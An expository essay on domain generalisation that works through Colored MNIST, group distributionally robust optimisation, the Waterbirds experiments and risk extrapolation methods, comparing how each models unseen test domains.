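# Modelling extrapolation to unseen domains in domain generalisation

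## What a model of unseen domains must specify

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a predictor on data from several sources and then using it on a source that supplied no training data. The usual example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier can score well by relying on the background, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach. This link between animal and background is stronger in photographs from some countries or years than in others. A learner that sees the sources separately, rather than pooled, might work out which links are safe to rely on.

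*Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013), an early paper on domain generalisation, distinguished the problem from most earlier work on transfer between datasets by the condition that the test data come from sources unavailable during training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) uses the same condition to distinguish domain generalisation, where the learner gets no data from the test domain, from unsupervised domain adaptation, where it gets unlabelled examples.

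A domain is one probability distribution over pairs of an input $x$ and a label $y$. ("Environment" and "group" are common synonyms.) The risk of a predictor $f$ on a domain $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_e}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

If the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, risk is the error rate. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the default training method, pools the data from all training domains and chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pool.

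### Coloured digits

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built Colored MNIST, a small test case that several later papers reuse. They started with MNIST's greyscale images of handwritten digits and labelled each image "low" for the digits 0 to 4 and "high" for 5 to 9. Then they flipped each label with probability 25%, so that even a perfect reader of digits is wrong a quarter of the time. Finally, they coloured high-labelled images red and low-labelled images green, but used the wrong colour for some fraction of the images. The domains differ in this fraction, the flip rate, which is 20% in one training domain, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test domain.

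Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, removed the images and kept two bits, one for shape and one for colour. The shape bit matches the label 75% of the time in every domain. The colour bit matches it except at the flip rate. With so little left, anyone can work out the error rates by hand for two simple rules, "go by shape" and "go by colour":

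| Error rate (%) | Training domain, flip rate 20% | Training domain, flip rate 10% | Test domain, flip rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape rule | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Colour rule | 20 | 10 | 90 |

Colour is the better clue on the training data, with an average error of 15% against 25% if the two domains are equally large. ERM therefore follows it. Kamath and colleagues calculated the ERM predictor under squared loss and found that its yes-or-no answer matches colour for all four combinations of the bits, so it is wrong 90% of the time in the test domain. Its squared loss there is 0.985, compared with 0.5 for a predictor that always outputs zero, halfway between the two labels.

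The two training domains do not show whether the test domain will have a flip rate of 90%, so this is not a defect of ERM. If the test domain had a flip rate of 15%, the colour rule would have been the right choice.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

If any domain may turn up and there are two possible labels, then for any fixed rule there is a domain in which every label is the opposite of the rule's answer, and the error is 100%. Tossing a coin gives an expected error of 50% in every domain, and no predictor can guarantee a lower error. This result is closely related to the "no free lunch" theorem, which *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains in the same way: for every distribution on which a classifier does well, there is an inverse one on which it does badly, and averaged over all distributions, no classifier beats random guessing on points outside the training set.

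The problem remains even if absurd labellings are ruled out and the learner knows that the truth is one of a few sensible rules. In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider an infinite supply of inputs, noise-free binary labels and a learner that knows the full list of candidate rules. The learner sees correct labels on a finite set of inputs and must get all the others right. Among any three different candidates, at least two must agree at each input, because there are only two labels. There are only three pairs and infinitely many inputs, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. A training set of any finite size can be drawn entirely from those inputs. The learner then receives identical data whichever of the two rules is true, so it gives the same answers in both cases. Since the rules differ somewhere outside the training set, it is wrong in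 at least one case.

If the coloured digits had no label noise and shape and colour agreed in every training image, the shape rule and the colour rule would fit the training data equally well, even with a million images.

Tolerating a small error doesn't help much either. Yang and colleagues prove a version in which the learner draws random training examples and only has to be approximately right. For any list of three or more rules, they construct a training distribution that covers infinitely many inputs but not all of them. At every sample size, there is a possible true rule for which the error stays above a fixed threshold with probability at least one half. These theorems show that some split between seen and unseen inputs defeats the learner, but not how common such splits are. For one fixed ordering of the inputs, such as short strings before long ones, a guarantee is possible for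 a finite list of rules. Yang and colleagues conclude that a guarantee depends on both the class of rules and the split. I see no way to avoid that conclusion on their premises, since the learner's data are the same in the two cases.

Guarantees become possible when the domains are restricted. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025), which studies predictors that may output several labels at once, gives negative results for unrestricted domains. It also gives a guarantee that holds with enough training domains, provided that the inputs for each label follow a Gaussian distribution whose covariance differs between domains only by a scale factor. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a far larger set of domains. They allow nearly any change to the inputs, but require that the average label depend on its direct causes in the same way in every domain and that the label's noise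 stay bounded. They note that arbitrary changes to how the label arises would make prediction impossible.

### The objective and its three choices

Most of the literature writes the task as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{test}}} R_e(f).$$

For each available predictor $f$, the inner maximum is its highest risk on any domain in $\mathcal{E}_{\text{test}}$. The outer minimum selects the predictor whose highest risk is lowest. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) describes this as a game in which the learner picks a predictor and an adversary then picks the domain. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the maximum runs over all the domains, while the learner has data from only some of them.

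A model must first specify the set of test domains $\mathcal{E}_{\text{test}}$, which can by itself determine which rule is best. Suppose a learner chooses between the two rules in the table by their worst error. If the set holds only the two training domains, the worst error is 20% for colour and 25% for shape, so colour is better. Adding the 90% domain raises colour's worst error to 90% and leaves shape's at 25%, so shape is now better, even though the training data are the same. Shape is the better of these two rules whenever the set includes a flip rate above 25%.

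A model must also specify the criterion for judging a rule on unseen domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues regard the worst case as often too conservative, because people who ask for good worst-case performance seldom expect an adversarial environment. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) instead assumes that the new domain is drawn at random, and studies how many training domains a learner needs. Judging rules by average error instead of worst-case error can change which one is preferred. If the 90% domain occurs 1% of the time and the 10% domain occurs otherwise, the colour rule has an average error of 10.8%, well below the shape rule's 25%, though its worst-case error is still very high.

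A model must also specify the number of rounds. The game above ends after one test domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues propose a repeated game, in which the learner faces one domain after another and may revise its predictor each time.

### Mixtures of domains

The simplest candidates for $\mathcal{E}_{\text{test}}$ come from mixing the training domains, and a picture helps. The two-bit example has eight possible combinations of shape, colour and label. A domain assigns a probability to each, so it is a point with eight coordinates. One coordinate is the probability of a high label with a high shape in red: 0.30 in the 20% domain and 0.3375 in the 10% domain. To mix the two domains, toss a weighted coin for each image and draw from the first domain with probability $\lambda$, otherwise from the second:

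$$p^{\lambda} = \lambda\,p_1 + (1-\lambda)\,p_2,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, $p^\lambda$ moves along the line segment between the two domains, which is their convex hull. With three training domains the hull is in general a triangle, and with more it is the corresponding higher-dimensional solid.

In the example, every mixture is a domain of the same family with a flip rate between 10% and 20%, so testing on one is interpolation. The 90% domain lies on the same line but seven segment lengths past the 20% end, so testing there is extrapolation. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the worst-case risk over the domains on the segment, and allowing negative weights extends the segment at both ends.

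Risk behaves very simply along this line. For a fixed predictor it is a weighted sum of losses, with the probabilities as weights:

$$R_p(f)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y).$$

The losses do not depend on the domain. Substitute $p^\lambda$ for $p$, split the sum in two, and the result is

$$R_{p^\lambda}(f)=\lambda R_{p_1}(f)+(1-\lambda)R_{p_2}(f).$$

A fixed predictor's risk on a mixture of domains is the average of its risks on those domains, weighted by their shares of the mixture. If 30% of the images come from the 20% domain and 70% from the 10% domain, the colour rule's error is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13%, and the shape rule's stays at 25%. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) uses this linearity to switch between reweighting distributions and reweighting risks. If the learner retrains for each mixture, the lowest attainable risk need not be linear in those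 shares.

### The other convex hull

"Extrapolation" has a second meaning that is easily confused with this one. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines it using the convex hull of the training inputs. Here each point is a single image, with one coordinate per pixel, and a new image counts as interpolation if it lies inside the hull of the training images.

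In high dimension, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training set. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points spread uniformly over a ball in $d$ dimensions, the chance of this tends to zero unless the number of training points exceeds roughly $2^{d/2}/d$. At $d=100$ that is about eleven trillion. Real images behave much the same way, and so do the internal representations of a trained network. In 30 randomly chosen dimensions of one such representation, Balestriero and colleagues found that 14% of MNIST test images and 1% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of their training sets. Image classifiers often do very well on these ordinary test sets, so they conclude that being outside the input hull does not indicate how well a model generalises.

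Conversely, the test inputs can lie inside the hull of the training inputs while the test distribution lies outside the hull of the training distributions. In the two-bit example, all four combinations of shape and colour occur in every domain, so the learner has already seen every possible test input, and there is no extrapolation under the input-based definition. The colour rule is still wrong 90% of the time, because the test distribution is far outside the hull of the training distributions.

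*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* connects the two senses of extrapolation by suggesting that domains, like images, may vary along many dimensions, in which case a new domain will probably fall outside the convex hull of the training domains. This is plausible, but it depends on how domains arise in practice, which can't be determined from the geometry of images.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

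A model of unseen domains must also specify what may change between domains. Any distribution over inputs and labels factors into $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, where $p(x)$ describes how often each input occurs and $p(y\mid x)$ describes how the label depends on the input. Covariate shift is a change in $p(x)$ only, while concept shift is a change in $p(y\mid x)$.

In Colored MNIST, both the distribution of inputs and the probability of a label given an input change between domains. Shape and colour agree in 65% of images in the 20% domain, 70% in the 10% domain and 30% in the test domain, so the inputs shift. A green image with the shape of a high digit has a 43% probability of being labelled "high" in the 20% domain, 25% in the 10% domain and 96% in the test domain, so the best prediction for the same image depends on its domain.

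*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) constructs a contrasting version with only covariate shift. Each image gets a random colour, and the coloured image enters the dataset with a probability that depends on whether its colour matches its label. Colour and label are again correlated, and the correlation reverses at test time, but $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in every domain, so a predictor that has learned the right answer for every image remains correct at test time.

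Many methods assume that $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in every domain. This is false for the original coloured digits, where the probability of a label given the same image is 43% in one training domain and 25% in the other. The relation between the label and the shape bit alone is stable, since they match 75% of the time in all three domains. A predictor that uses only stable relations, such as the shape rule, is called an invariant predictor. Data from the two training domains can show that the relation between colour and label changes, but no amount of it can show that the relation between shape and label will hold in the next domain, so this must be assumed.

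## Covering every mixture of the training domains

Suppose that $\mathcal{E}_{\text{test}}$ is the convex hull of $E$ training domains. The adversary then picks non-negative weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_E$ that sum to one. Because risk is linear in these weights, the adversary gains nothing by mixing. Let $M$ be the largest of a fixed predictor's training-domain risks. Then

$$R_{p^\lambda}(f)=\sum_{e=1}^{E}\lambda_e R_e(f)\;\le\;\sum_{e=1}^{E}\lambda_e M = M,$$

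and the adversary reaches $M$ by putting all the weight on a domain where the risk is $M$. In geometric terms, a linear function on the hull peaks at a corner. This holds for every predictor, so

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;\max_{p\,\in\,\text{hull}} R_p(f)\;=\;\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;\max_{1\le e\le E} R_e(f).$$

Rosenfeld and colleagues state this equality as their first proposition. It means that guarding against infinitely many mixtures is the same problem as guarding against the worst training domain. The only requirement on the predictor and the loss is that the risks are finite, so the result covers neural networks as well as simple rules. The right-hand side is the objective of group DRO.

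In the coloured-digit example, ERM and group DRO both pick the colour rule, which has a lower average error than the shape rule (15% against 25%) and a lower worst-domain error (20% against 25%). Colour gives the most accurate answer for every combination of the two bits in both training domains, so no reweighting of these domains could favour another rule. Group DRO's guarantee of at most 20% error holds for flip rates from 10% to 20%, but does not cover the test domain.

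Group DRO can choose a different rule from ERM when different rules are best in different training domains. Suppose the training flip rates were 10% and 30%. The colour rule's average error would be 20%, so ERM would still choose it, but its worst error would be 30%, so group DRO would choose the shape rule. The shape rule would also do well at a flip rate of 90%, but the guarantee would not cover that domain because the hull would only include flip rates from 10% to 30%.

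### Solving group DRO

The worst domain depends on the predictor, and a change that helps in one domain can make another the worst. A learner therefore cannot simply find the worst domain once and train on it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, keep a weight for each training domain and adjust the weights and the predictor in turn. Stripped of its sampling details, a round goes as follows:

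1. Measure the current predictor's loss on each domain.
2. Multiply each domain's weight by $e^{\eta\times\text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a positive step size, and rescale the weights to sum to one. Domains with high loss gain weight at the expense of the others.
3. Change the predictor a little in the direction that lowers the weighted loss.

The version of the example with flip rates of 10% and 30% can be worked by hand. The learner chooses between the two rules, the domains start with equal weights, and $\eta=1$. Colour has the lower weighted error at first, 20%, so the learner chooses it. Colour's losses in the two domains are 0.3 and 0.1, so after one round the weight of the 30% domain is $e^{0.3}/(e^{0.3}+e^{0.1})$, or 0.55. After six rounds that weight is 0.77 and colour's weighted error is 25.4%, which is higher than shape's, so the learner switches to shape. Shape has the same loss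 in both domains, so both weights grow by the same factor and rescaling returns them to their previous values. With the original flip rates of 10% and 20%, colour's weighted error can never exceed 20%, so the learner never switches.

In practice each round uses a single example or a small batch, and Sagawa and colleagues report a running time within 5% of ordinary training. They found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the highest average loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they prove that if the predictor's parameters are averaged over $T$ rounds, the expected gap between its worst-case loss and the lowest attainable one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the support for using the algorithm on neural networks comes from experiments.

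### Waterbirds

The best-known of these experiments used Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting bird photographs onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The groups are the four combinations of bird and background. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

The network was a ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, with enough parameters to fit every training image. Once it does, its loss is close to zero in all four groups. The average loss and the worst-group loss are then both near their minimum, and group DRO has no high-loss group to give more weight to. The errors appear only on new images and are most frequent in the small groups.

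Regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits its training data, restores the difference between the two objectives. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds. One was a penalty on the sum of squared parameters (an $\ell_2$ penalty), 10,000 times stronger than the usual setting. The other was early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. The accuracies on the worst group were:

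| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |

Average test accuracy stayed between 93% and 98% throughout. Regularisation on its own made ERM worse on the smallest groups. A network that can no longer fit every training example has to misclassify some, and misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land lowers average training accuracy by only 1.2 points. Group DRO avoids this because it minimises the loss on the worst group. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite this work as finding that group DRO gives no better solutions than strongly regularised ERM, but the second row of the table shows a difference of 63 points.

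Sagawa and colleagues describe ERM and group DRO as performing similarly under standard regularisation. Both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, but group DRO was 17 points ahead on Waterbirds. The methods can differ because many different networks fit the training images perfectly, and the two need not arrive at the same one.

Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in test than in training, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant tuned on validation data. This pushes the network to fit small groups more closely than large ones. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

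A simpler remedy is to fix the weights in advance, such as by sampling equally often from every group. In a wider search over settings, equal sampling reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, it reached 64.8% on the worst group, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO. For convex losses, the group DRO solution is always optimal for some fixed weighting, but finding that weighting means solving an equally hard problem. For non-convex losses, such a weighting may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points and one parameter where the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

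The Waterbirds groups also show that the result depends heavily on how domains are defined. Suppose we pool the coloured digits from the two original training domains and sort them by whether the colour matches the label. The matching images form a domain with a flip rate of 0% and the others form one with a flip rate of 100%, so their hull contains every flip rate, including 90%. The colour rule's worst error over this hull is 100% and the shape rule's is 25%, so group DRO now picks the shape rule from the same images. However, whoever sorts the images must already suspect colour, as Sagawa and colleagues suspected the backgrounds.

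### Known groups in new proportions

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, show that letting the adversary reweight single images instead of groups defeats the purpose in classification. Their adversary may change the weight of each training example separately, as long as the new distribution stays within a given divergence of the old one. When the loss is the error rate, worst-case risk ranks classifiers in the same order as ordinary risk, until the worst-case risk reaches 100%.

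This is because every mistake counts equally. The adversary raises the error by moving weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones, and how much it can raise the error depends only on the number of mistakes. Suppose the average squared difference between the weights and 1 is at most 0.1. For the error rates in the example, a classifier with error $R$ then has a worst-case error of $R+\sqrt{0.1\,R(1-R)}$. The colour rule's error rises from 15% to 26% and the shape rule's from 25% to 39%, so the colour rule still has the lower error.

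Classifiers usually train on a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as cross-entropy, and much of the result still holds. Hu and colleagues prove that if the predictor can be any function and the training distribution is fully known, the robust problem has a solution that makes the best predictions for that distribution. With finite data, robust training behaves like ordinary training with a steeper loss, which makes it more sensitive to outliers.

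If the adversary must reweight whole groups, these results no longer hold, because two classifiers with the same overall error can spread their mistakes differently across groups. For small shifts under the same measure of divergence, with radius $\delta$, the worst-case risk is

$$R(f)+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_z p(z)\,\bigl(R_z(f)-R(f)\bigr)^2},$$

where $p(z)$ is group $z$'s share of the training data and $R_z(f)$ is the risk within it. The second term is the spread of the group risks, so a classifier with even performance scores better.

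Hu and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on eight datasets, using the labels as groups and letting their proportions shift. On a letter-recognition dataset, training against these shifts cut the worst-case error from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised the ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%. On a satellite-image dataset, it brought no gain.

The hull is the right model when a population consists of known groups whose proportions will change while the cases within each group stay the same, so $p(z)$ is free and $p(x,y\mid z)$ is fixed. Hu and colleagues suggest grouping data by label, by subtype of a label (such as influenza types A, B and C), or by time and place of collection. A clinic that has recorded the influenza type in past cases, and expects the mix to differ next winter, can cover every possible mix by guarding against the worst type. It does not need to know the type of a new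 case. If one type began to cause different symptoms, $p(x,y\mid z)$ would change and the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Hulls of means and covariances

Under extra conditions, guarding against the worst training domain also protects against some domains that are not mixtures of the training distributions. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, study regression, where the label is a number. Write $f_e(x)$ for the average label at input $x$ in domain $e$. If the inputs have the same distribution in every domain and the label noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared error of a predictor $f$ is

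$$R_e(f)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f_e(X)-f(X))^2\bigr]+\sigma^2.$$

Squared distance is convex in $f_e$, so among all weighted averages of the training functions $f_e$, the error is again highest at one of the training functions. The guarantee therefore covers every domain whose conditional mean is a weighted average of the training domains' conditional means. Suppose that labels follow the line $y=x$ in one training domain and $y=-x$ in the other, with a little noise. An even mixture has labels scattered around both lines, so its conditional mean is zero. The guarantee also covers a domain whose labels all lie close to zero, which has the same conditional mean but is not a mixture of the two.

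Both conditions matter. If noise can differ between domains, an unseen domain can be noisier than any training domain and so have a higher squared error. The coloured digits fail the condition on inputs, since shape and colour agree more often in one training domain than in the other. The hull of conditional means also excludes the test domain, because a green image with a high shape is far more likely to have the label "high" in that domain than in either training domain.

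Freni and colleagues apply the objective to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Their preferred method grows the trees as usual, then resets the leaves' predicted values to minimise the largest training-domain error. With three simulated domains, this lowered the largest mean squared error from 24.9 to 16.8, close to the theoretical minimum of 16.6, but raised the pooled error from 12.8 to 13.7.

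They also predicted Californian house prices, training on 20 counties and testing on five others, for five different splits. Their method's worst-county error was lower than an ordinary forest's in four splits, and the difference was significant in three. The held-out counties may lie outside both hulls, so the theorem does not guarantee these gains. Group DRO with a neural network did worse than the ordinary forest in all five splits, but the two differ in model type as well as objective.

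*Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to data without labels. Principal component analysis summarises many variables by a few directions that retain as much of the variance as possible. The paper instead chooses directions that do best in the worst training domain, rather than on the pooled data. The variance that a set of directions retains is linear in the covariance matrix, so the corner argument applies to covariances. The guarantee covers any zero-mean distribution whose covariance lies in the hull of the training covariances.

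In one example, two domains have three uncorrelated variables, with variances of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 in the first domain and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 in the second. The best single direction for the pooled data is the first variable, which captures 90% of the variance in the first domain and none in the second. A direction between the first and third variables captures 36% in both. On measurements of gas and energy exchange between ecosystems and the atmosphere, the worst-case method raised the variance explained in the worst unseen region by a median of 16.6% in relative terms over 20 splits. Average performance on the training regions fell by a median of 7.5%.

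### Control over caution

The training domains completely determine the hull, so the user cannot adjust how cautious the method is. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization*, object that this can make the solution too conservative. This happens with the coloured digits if a third training domain is added with a flip rate of 26%, where the colour rule errs 26% of the time against 25% for shape. The new domain is a corner of the hull however small its share of the images, so group DRO switches to shape. This lowers the error by one percentage point in the new domain but raises it by five in the 20% domain and 15 in the 10% domain. In regression, a domain with unusually noisy labels can dominate in the same way, unless one minimises excess risk instead.

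A version of this problem arises when Group DRO is used to train language models. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains one small model to imitate three specialist models, in mathematics, code and following instructions. The loss in each domain measures how far the small model's next-word probabilities are from the specialist's. Group DRO's weights set each domain's share of the training, so that the weakest skill gets the most.

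The method worked poorly when Chen and colleagues applied it directly, because they could estimate each loss from only a few sampled answers. The apparent worst domain changed 52 times in 145 steps. At one point the measured code loss jumped to about 30 times its typical level, which raised code's weight from 0.30 to 0.56. The weight stayed high after code was no longer the worst domain, because each weight is a running product of factors $e^{\eta\times\text{loss}}$ and a burst stays in the product at every later step. When they used the raw losses, all the training eventually went to code, whose loss was naturally larger. Instruction following received almost none, although it had slipped furthest from its own best level. Their revised scheduler limits the effect of bursts, makes only small changes when the differences are within the noise, and compares each domain with its own best level.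 In their own tests with a three-billion-parameter student, it ranked first on most of six benchmarks.

Li and colleagues replace the hull with a ball fitted around the training distributions, each represented as a point in a space of functions. They assume that the training distributions and the unseen one are independent draws from a common source. A single parameter sets the level of caution. A ball that encloses every training point also contains all their mixtures and usually other distributions, but a smaller ball can exclude an outlying domain.

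But the hull can have such a control too. Hu and colleagues limit how far the group proportions may move from those in the training data. With their radius of 0.5 and the squared measure of divergence above, a domain that supplied 1% of the data could grow to about 8% of the test distribution, so the 26% domain would no longer determine which rule is chosen. Such a limit can only shrink the hull. Reaching flip rates beyond those of the training domains requires a larger set, which risk extrapolation (REx) obtains by allowing negative weights.

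## Going beyond mixtures with negative weights

Group DRO protects against every mixture of the training domains, but the next shift may be larger than any in the training data. If the flip rate was 10% last year and is 20% this year, next year's might be 30%. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, by Krueger and colleagues, assumes that new domains will differ in the same ways the training domains do, but perhaps by more.

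A weighted sum of the two training domains can reach a flip rate of 30% if one weight is negative: twice the 20% domain minus the 10% domain has a flip rate of 2 × 20 − 10 = 30%. The weights still sum to one, so the probabilities do too. Krueger and colleagues keep this condition but let each weight fall as low as $-\alpha$, where the user chooses $\alpha$. Rosenfeld and colleagues call the results bounded affine combinations:

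$$\sum_{e=1}^{E}\lambda_e\,p_e,\qquad \sum_{e=1}^{E}\lambda_e=1,\qquad \lambda_e\ge-\alpha.$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the convex hull. A positive $\alpha$ stretches the hull by a factor of $1+E\alpha$ around its centre, the equal mixture of all $E$ domains, and keeps its shape. For example, $\alpha=0.5$ doubles the length of the segment between two training domains but stretches the hull of ten domains sixfold. A given $\alpha$ is therefore a stronger assumption when there are more domains.

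### The minimax objective

Minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx) chooses the predictor whose highest risk over this larger set is lowest. To find that highest risk, let $M$ be the largest of a fixed predictor's training risks and let $d_e=M-R_e(f)$ be the amount by which domain $e$ falls short of it. Since the weights sum to one,

$$\sum_{e}\lambda_e R_e(f)=M-\sum_{e}\lambda_e d_e.$$

No $d_e$ is negative, so the adversary does best by giving the lowest possible weight, $-\alpha$, to every domain except a worst one. That domain takes the remaining weight, $1+(E-1)\alpha$. The result is

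$$M+\alpha\sum_{e}\bigl(M-R_e(f)\bigr)=(1+E\alpha)\max_{e}R_e(f)-\alpha\sum_{e}R_e(f).$$

Rosenfeld and colleagues state this as their Proposition 2. An infinite set again reduces to $E$ cases, one for each corner of the stretched hull, and the learner can compute all of them from the $E$ training risks.

The left-hand side is the worst training risk plus a penalty for every domain in which the predictor has a lower risk. Oddly, this means a predictor can improve its score by doing worse in its best domain. Krueger and colleagues accept this because a large difference in risk between two training domains suggests an even larger risk if the shift between them continues in the same direction.

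A very large $\alpha$ forces the training risks to be equal. If the largest and smallest differ by $\varepsilon$, the objective is at least $M+\alpha\varepsilon$, which grows without limit as $\alpha$ grows unless $\varepsilon=0$. A predictor with risk $R$ in every training domain is also guaranteed to have risk $R$ on any affine combination of them, however extreme the weights, because $\sum_e\lambda_e R=R$. Equal risks alone don't make a predictor good, since a coin toss achieves them too, but the term $M$ still favours the predictor with the lowest common risk.

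### The coloured digits with negative weights

With two training domains, the objective is the larger risk plus $\alpha$ times the difference between the two risks. This is 20% + 10%·$\alpha$ for the colour rule and always 25% for the shape rule. The set covers flip rates from 10% − 10%·$\alpha$ to 20% + 10%·$\alpha$. The figures below are calculated from the two-bit example and are not published results.

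| $\alpha$ | Flip rates in the set (%) | Colour rule, worst case (%) | Shape rule, worst case (%) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to 20 | 20 | 25 | Colour |
| 0.5 | 5 to 25 | 25 | 25 | Tie |
| 1 | 0 to 30 | 30 | 25 | Shape |
| 7 | −60 to 90 | 90 | 25 | Shape |

The choice switches at $\alpha=0.5$, even if the learner may use any rule based on the two bits, including one that answers partly at random. Under Group DRO, the choice never switches.

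The test domain, with its flip rate of 90%, is eight times the 20% domain minus seven times the 10% domain, so the set contains it only when $\alpha \geq 7$. The learner still finds the right rule for it at a much smaller $\alpha$, because the set only has to include a flip rate above 25%.

But choosing $\alpha$ still requires guessing how far the shift will go. If the new domain had a flip rate of 15%, a learner with $\alpha=1$ would make ten more errors per hundred images than one with $\alpha=0$.

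### Signed measures

The table's last row includes a flip rate of −60%, which no real domain can have. That end of the set is eight times the 10% domain minus seven times the 20% domain. A high label with a high shape in green has probability 0.0375 in the 10% domain and 0.075 in the 20% domain, so the combination gives it 8 × 0.0375 − 7 × 0.075 = −0.225. A function that sums to one but may give some events a negative "probability" is a signed measure. On this signed measure, the colour rule has an "error rate" of −60%, and a rule that always answers the opposite of colour has an "error rate" of 160%.

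The set includes signed measures as soon as $\alpha$ exceeds 1, long before the set reaches the test domain. If an outcome is $k$ times as likely in one domain as in a second, its probability at the corner farthest from the first domain is proportional to $(1+\alpha)-\alpha k$, which is negative once $\alpha>1/(k-1)$. Wrongly coloured digits are twice as likely in the 20% domain, so $k=2$ and the limit on $\alpha$ is 1. If an input can occur in one domain but never in the other, as with photographs and pencil sketches, every $\alpha$ above zero produces negative probabilities.

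Krueger and colleagues illustrate the problem with four domains described by two independent bits. The first bit is 1 with probability 0.4 or 0.6, and the second with probability 0.1 or 0.9. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ stretches the set of domains threefold around its centre. The first probability then ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, which is reasonable, but the second ranges from −0.7 to 1.7. A single $\alpha$ stretches every direction by the same factor, so it can be too large for one kind of shift and too small for another.

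Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that treating the method as a reweighting of risks instead of distributions avoids negative probabilities. The objective is then well defined, since it only requires the training risks to be finite. Its guarantee is less clear, because although the value is an upper bound on the risk in every real domain within the set, it may come from a corner of the set that is not a real domain. The method is then more cautious than the model of shift requires. Removing the signed measures would fix this, but the learner would need to know which combinations have negative probabilities, and it cannot learn that from the training risks.

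Negative weights also make optimisation harder. Subtracting one convex function from another can produce a non-convex function, so the convergence guarantee for group DRO may not hold even when each training risk is convex. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove a hardness result for the repeated game.

### Penalising the variance

For most of their experiments, Krueger and colleagues use a simpler method, V-REx, which adds the variance of the training risks to their sum:

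$$\sum_{e=1}^{E}R_e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\bigl(R_1(f),\dots,R_E(f)\bigr).$$

With $\beta=0$, V-REx is ERM on domains of equal size. As $\beta$ grows, the variance comes to dominate, and in the limit V-REx forces equal risks, as MM-REx does.

The two methods are easiest to compare when there are two training domains. Twice the MM-REx objective is then

$$R_1+R_2+(1+2\alpha)\,|R_1-R_2|,$$

while V-REx minimises

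$$R_1+R_2+\tfrac{\beta}{4}(R_1-R_2)^2.$$

The gradient of the absolute difference with respect to the risks stays the same size however close the risks are, and it changes direction whenever the other domain becomes the worst. Training can therefore jump back and forth around the point where the risks are equal. The gradient of the squared difference shrinks as the risks get closer. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective, and suggest that its smoother gradients may be the reason.

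In the coloured-digit example, the colour rule's risks of 0.2 and 0.1 sum to 0.3 and have a variance of 0.0025. The shape rule's risks sum to 0.5 and have zero variance. Between these two rules, V-REx selects the shape rule once $\beta$ exceeds 80. If the learner can randomise between the rules, it gives shape some weight once $\beta$ exceeds 40 and approaches the pure shape rule as $\beta$ increases.

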